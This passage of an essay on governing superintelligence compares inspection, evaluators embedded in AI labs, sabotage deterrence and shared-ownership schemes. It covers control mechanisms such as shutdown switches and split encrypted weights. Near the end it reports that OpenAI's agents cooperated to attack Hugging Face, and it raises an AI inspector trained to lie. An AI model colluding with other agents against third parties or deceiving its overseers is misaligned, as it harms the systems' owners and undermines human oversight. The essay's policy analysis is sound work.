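Each side would then have to trust the equipment. If the checks depended on security features inside Nvidia's chips, China would be relying on an American company. Some proposals also include an off switch that disables a chip when its licence expires. After Washington cut the world off from Fable 5 in June 2026, few governments would want a foreign authority to control such a switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

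So inspection only changes what a state has to trust. Still, China would be better off trusting a device its own engineers had taken apart than the word of an American president. Ansari thinks such devices don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. International nuclear inspections work on the same principle.

A record of cooperation might also let states inspect each other less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, agents check on a partner until they have seen enough cooperation, then check less often. This saves effort when the stakes are modest, but with superintelligence, a state could comply for years and then cheat once inspections became less frequent.

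### Inspectors inside AI companies

Companies should be easier to inspect than states, because their own government can order them to let inspectors in. The US government hasn't done so, which leaves the companies to choose their own inspectors.

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow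 redactions, which METR can publicly question.

An embedded evaluator can find out much more than someone who tests a finished model. METR's approach to an incident includes reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying whether the training encouraged the behaviour. European law already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but they can't report incidents they haven't noticed. An embedded evaluator could make this reporting more reliable by checking whether the company is looking for them.

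According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has set four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. These are sensible, but the company's arrangements so far meet them unevenly. METR has broad access and considerable freedom to publish, but the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval before it publishes anything.

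Inspection is weakest on independence. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. Accenture would probably not meet that standard. METR is more independent, but Anthropic still chose it.

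Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Anthropic could fix that by admitting more people. A more serious difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority that can punish the bank, while METR can publish criticism but can't stop a training run.

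Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI. The company said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

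Legislation could make these checks more durable, because a company can't cancel an audit required by law as easily as one it has volunteered for. Anthropic has backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, as The Decoder reported, and the Illinois bill, SB 315, also provides for audits. But a legally required audit is not much more independent if the company still picks the auditor. By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws were no longer enough. He asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Models would have to pass these tests before release, just as aircraft have to pass theirs.

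Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators publish, because details about a model's training could help competitors or criminals. But outsiders may need the same details to judge the risk. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR's right to contest redactions seems a reasonable compromise. If METR says that Anthropic has hidden something important, the public will have reason to be suspicious, even without knowing what was hidden.

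### Threatening sabotage instead

Some states may neither trust each other nor let inspectors in. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such states could still restrain each other by threatening sabotage. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

A superintelligence project endangers rival states whether or not its owner keeps control of it, so they have a strong reason to disable it before it succeeds. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are so easy to sabotage and so hard to protect that a state expecting this response wouldn't try for dominance.

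In the assurance game, a credible threat of sabotage makes racing alone less rewarding and holding back alone less dangerous, as inspection does, but it requires no agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states will break a treaty if nobody threatens force, and catching a cheat does achieve little if there are no consequences.

But a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. If inspectors can't find a secret data centre, saboteurs might not find it either, so MAIM is a poor answer to the most serious weakness of inspection.

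The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but a training run that might lead to superintelligence can look much like one for a better chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong unpredictably, which helps saboteurs hide their work. For the same reason, a government could mistake an ordinary bug for an attack, or miss a real attack and so not be deterred by it. And sabotage might only delay a developer that had saved a copy of its model.

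Barnett says leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, in which case the threat wouldn't deter anyone. He replies that leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to act. His reply is plausible for a treaty both sides believe in, but MAIM is meant to work without a treaty. Katzke and Futerman count attacks on data centres among the main dangers of racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of such attacks will prevent a race. The threat might well prevent most races, but it could still start a war if it failed once.

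Hendrycks and colleagues recognise many of these problems. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspection, so that a rival doesn't attack a site that is only running consumer services. More speculatively, they suggest having AI systems do the inspecting. An AI inspector could read a developer's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, while a human inspector would remember the secrets. Each country would need to be sure that the other hadn't trained the inspector to lie, and nobody can yet test for that reliably.

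Deterrence of this kind therefore needs inspection to be safe, and not every state can use it. Kenya, for example, can't credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre. It might benefit if a standoff delayed superintelligence, but it would have no say in how the standoff ended.

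## Would shared ownership be more trustworthy than any single custodian?

Several writers think it would be safer to share advanced AI among many countries or investors than to leave it with one company or state. Even a country like Kenya, which can't threaten an American data centre, could own part of the organisation that runs one. Anyone who proposes shared ownership has to settle who the owners are, how they vote and who holds the model weights. They also have to explain what would stop the strongest owner, almost certainly the United States, from taking over once the AI was powerful enough.

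Governments have barely started on anything like shared ownership. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative in October to speed up science with AI and give researchers more access to advanced computing. This is far more limited than joint ownership of a frontier model.

### An American project with allied partners

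In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading Western AI companies. The allies might include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The partners would jointly pay for data centres that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and use them to train the largest models.

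Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks a project to build advanced AI should have seven qualities:

- Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly.
- Secure: thieves can't get hold of the models.
- Safe: it doesn't deploy a system until rigorous tests have shown that the system is safe.
- Non-adversarial: it doesn't start a race that leads people to take shortcuts.
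- Peaceful: it doesn't provoke other states into conflict.
- Not prone to misuse: its owners are unlikely to use AI to harm people's rights or undermine democracy.
- Feasible: it has a realistic chance of happening.

He ranks an allied project above a private company and a purely national project on five of these. The allied project comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

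The high ranking on misuse depends on allies restraining the United States, but they would have no formal power to do so. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, one vote per country, and votes in proportion to money contributed. He expects Washington to reject all three, because they could cause deadlock or let other countries outvote it. More probably, the US government would make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in their countries could hold copies of the weights under supervision.

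Allies could complain and, if that failed, leave. Leaving would be a serious threat at first, because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. But the threat would weaken over time. If the Netherlands left after the project had built a very powerful model, the United States would still have the weights and the chips it had already bought. Britain and Canada had a similar experience with the Manhattan Project. They contributed research and scientists, but Belfield notes that the United States gave them no part in its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

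Belfield responds to complaints about an American veto by arguing that the United States wouldn't join without one, and that even consultation has some value. A president would find it hard to start a secret training run, or plan a surprise attack with AI, if officials in several countries had to know about it. This would make American custody easier to verify, but allies that could see a dangerous decision coming and couldn't stop it would have little share in custody.

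### Borrowing from a satellite consortium

Forethought's proposal would give allies real votes. It is based on Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. But fourteen important kinds of decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so that Europe couldn't block them forever. In 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent.

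The United States had the technology to build the Intelsat network alone. It shared control largely because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a network on them would have undermined that goal. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share an important technology when sharing serves its own interests.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The project would hire one or more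 private companies to develop the AI.

Votes would depend on ownership, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree to pass a major decision, but it could block one alone.

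The rule about founders could be the only check on the United States. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent, which would carry no votes. If only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or about 68 per cent, which is enough to pass the two-thirds vote alone.

Forethought also wants physical protection against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

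This would protect stored weights well, but developers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. If American soldiers seized a data centre while the model was running, they might get a usable copy unless someone shut the data centre down first. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

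Timing is another difficulty. Forethought's draft treaty is temporary, and its members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's temporary terms worked out well for Europe because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow, and then the United States would have little reason to give up votes when members negotiated the permanent terms.

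Forethought supports the idea only tentatively. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, the author reports having become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to solve alignment without such a project.

Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high. Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so it would encourage China to buy shares and join later. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training such models would lose all AI-related trade.

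### The Baruch Plan

China would have to decide whether to believe that promise, and the Soviet Union once faced a similar choice. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that the United States was willing to put atomic energy under an international authority. This authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

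Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons before working out the controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and given up their own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some. The United States could also count on a friendly majority at the UN, so an authority without a veto looked to the Soviets much like an American-controlled one.

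The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan couldn't work without the Soviets, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin already had a bomb programme and may never have intended to give it up. But the Americans gave him little reason to reconsider. They tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

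Forethought's proposal would put China in a position similar to the Soviet Union's in 1946. China would have to stop training its best models in return for promises from a project in which the United States had most of the votes. Intelsat never had this problem because it didn't need Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but the network stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. A rival project to build superintelligence could endanger everyone, so Intelsat's success without the Soviet Union is weak evidence that an AI project could succeed without China.

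Belfield's partial reply is that the members of a joint project would have to tell each other when a training run was starting, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. They could pass some of this on to China, and might eventually admit inspectors. The two sides could then make concessions in small steps and check each one, which Baruch and Gromyko never managed to arrange.

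### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies keep developing AI but let people, pension funds and governments all over the world buy their shares. The plan would rely on the stock market and avoid treaties at first. Rivals such as China could invest too, with each country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them.

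Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry more votes than others. Class A shares would have one vote each, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000, but every share would earn the same profit. He gives these numbers only as an illustration. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares:

| Class | Possible buyers | Shares | Part of profits | Votes | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | 900 | 90% | 900 | 31.1% |
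| B | Citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI | 99 | 9.9% | 990 | 34.3% |
| C | Founders and other key parties | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 34.6% |

If the company pays out $1 billion, Class A shareholders get $900 million but less than a third of the votes. The owner of the single Class C share gets $1 million but has more votes than all of them together.

If Chinese investors reached the 20 per cent limit by buying 200 Class A shares, they would get a fifth of the profits but only 6.9 per cent of the votes. If China accepted the framework and its investors bought all 99 Class B shares and 101 Class A shares, they would get the same fifth of the profits but 37.8 per cent of the votes. The company would therefore need a separate limit on votes, because a limit on shares would not limit control.

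Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, and he argues that even unequal share ownership is fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, because the other 95.8 per cent of humanity would own none of it.

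This is a fair point about profits but less convincing about control, because the calculation ignores special classes of shares. Many investors also let fund managers vote for them, and Bostrom notes that three fund managers control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. An American with no savings would have no vote in a company but could still vote for the government that ran a national project.

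Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought the industry closer to Bostrom's model, but mainly in who shares the profits. The founders kept a majority of the votes on most matters, so foreign investors can share in Anthropic's success but cannot change how it behaves.

The company would hold the weights, so the host government could seize them. Bostrom warns that the company would be a tempting political target if it earned enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. He hopes that rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would defend its property rights. The company could also keep data centres and copies of its weights abroad.

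Another of his safeguards would give several governments a joint veto. Each would regularly send a coded message to the company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, six would have to stop sending theirs to shut the data centres down. This seems better than Forethought's proposal to give every founder its own switch, which would let one government threaten to stop the whole project to get its way.

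Even so, a government can control a company without seizing it, as Washington did with its Fable 5 order in June 2026. Foreign shareholders would have kept their shares but lost access to the model like everyone else. Bostrom accepts that the host country could restrict sales abroad, and that China would probably continue its own projects for this reason. He replies that China would have even more reason to continue them if it owned no part of the American projects.

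The investors who protect a company from a greedy government might also protect it from sensible intervention. If officials wanted to stop a dangerous training run, they would face opposition from shareholders around the world who stood to lose money.

### Letting nobody build it

Shared ownership doesn't help if the owners can't control the AI. MIRI, a research institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that superintelligence would most likely cause human extinction if "any nation or group" built it soon with anything like current methods. On this view, no owner would be suitable, whether single or shared. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a February 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast, Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit Control AI, argued for a worldwide ban on systems that can outsmart and overpower humans.

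The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would lift the ban on two conditions. According to Marketing AI Institute, scientists would have to agree broadly that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and there would have to be "strong public buy-in". A safe system built by a single company or country would still lack the public consent that the second condition requires.

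A reply to Miotti in the magazine Persuasion calls proposals like his "unrealistic and ineffectual". It disputes that AI could improve itself without limit, and warns that a ban might block the tools people need to survive other disasters. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's models available for such work, but would delay any cure that only a superintelligence could find. Someone who thinks the danger is real could reasonably accept that delay.

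People who accept the danger may still doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that research would move to less regulated countries and that China would gain a monopoly. That is a good objection to a ban in the West alone, but Miotti wants a global one. Belfield's work on chips suggests one way to enforce a global ban, though he designed his scheme to support regulation. Governments would register advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed outside the agreement. He points out that only one to three companies can do many of the steps in making AI chips, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

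Chip controls wouldn't catch everyone, because inspectors could miss a hidden data centre. If the most determined cheat were the only one to keep going, the ban would have removed its competitors. The case for a ban is therefore much stronger if cheating would only produce a small, slow project, which inspectors would have time to find.

OpenAI now supports limiting AI development without banning it. In a post on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman asked AI labs to agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal,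 2026). But if the agreement were only among labs, any of them could break it as easily as drop its own safety policy.

### Letting many people have it

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks tight control is the greater danger. In *Plural AI* (2026), he argues for many competing AI systems with no common owner and no vote, including open-weight ones that nobody can take back. Competition would stop any one company from dominating, since customers can change models easily. People would also use each developer's AI to check the others'.

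Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and worked at Microsoft for 13 years. He groups AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control over printing presses because they could spread evil books as well as useful ones. Naam thinks the pope had reason to fear for his own institution's power, but not for the good of the world.

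The comparison is a useful warning about people who want to control information for everyone's safety. But unlike a book, an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers by itself.

Naam responds to worries about misuse by arguing that defenders need powerful AI too. He points out that many attackers already use closed commercial models whose safeguards they have bypassed. He expects more computer break-ins in the near future, but thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. That is plausible for software, because a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because nobody can repair human bodies that quickly.

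AI systems might also cooperate instead of checking each other, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Those agents all came from one company, so the attack is only weak evidence against Naam's idea of having different developers' systems check each other. But different developers' systems might still share faults if they learned from similar data.

Naam says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. MIRI believes a superintelligent model would pose such a risk. They therefore disagree less about the value of freedom than about what a single model could do, and evidence on that second question could change either side's mind.

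### The proposals and the four tests

| Proposal | Competence | Aims | Accountability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership | Strong state security, but one very attractive target | Members' interests, with America's first | Allies can object or leave, but can't outvote Washington | Allies see a good deal; China sees what they choose to share |
| Intelsat model | Similar, with slower decisions and more places for leaks | Mainly members' interests, with some profits for others | Most founders must approve major decisions | Founders can check each other; outsiders depend on them |
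| Open global investment | The companies' own skill and security | Shareholders' interests, so mostly those of richer people | Host government and shareholders, with very unequal votes | Company filings, plus whatever regulators demand |
| Prohibition | Nobody has to control superintelligence, but inspectors must find secret projects | Avoiding catastrophe, at the cost of lost benefits | Depends on governments punishing powerful cheats | Good for large data centres, poor for small ones |
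| Plural AI | Varies, and the most careless developer may do the most harm | Many different interests | Customers and rivals, but nobody can recall open weights | Anyone can test open models; closed ones are harder to check |

The Intelsat model does best on accountability because it is the only form of shared ownership here that lets allies formally block an American decision. That power is also the main reason the US government might refuse it.

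The allied partnership and the Intelsat model both depend on a partial ban. Members of Forethought's project would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside it, and Belfield would eventually have chipmakers sell their most advanced chips first, or only, to the partnership. Someone would have to enforce these rules against companies at home and against China. People who reject Miotti's ban as unenforceable should have similar doubts about a shared project meant to have no competitors.

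Governments could combine prohibition with plural AI by setting a limit on capability. Many companies and countries could build and share AI below the limit, but nobody could build anything above it. This would spread today's AI widely without making anyone the custodian of a superintelligence. Naam might still object, because he thinks attempts to control AI can themselves lead to totalitarianism.
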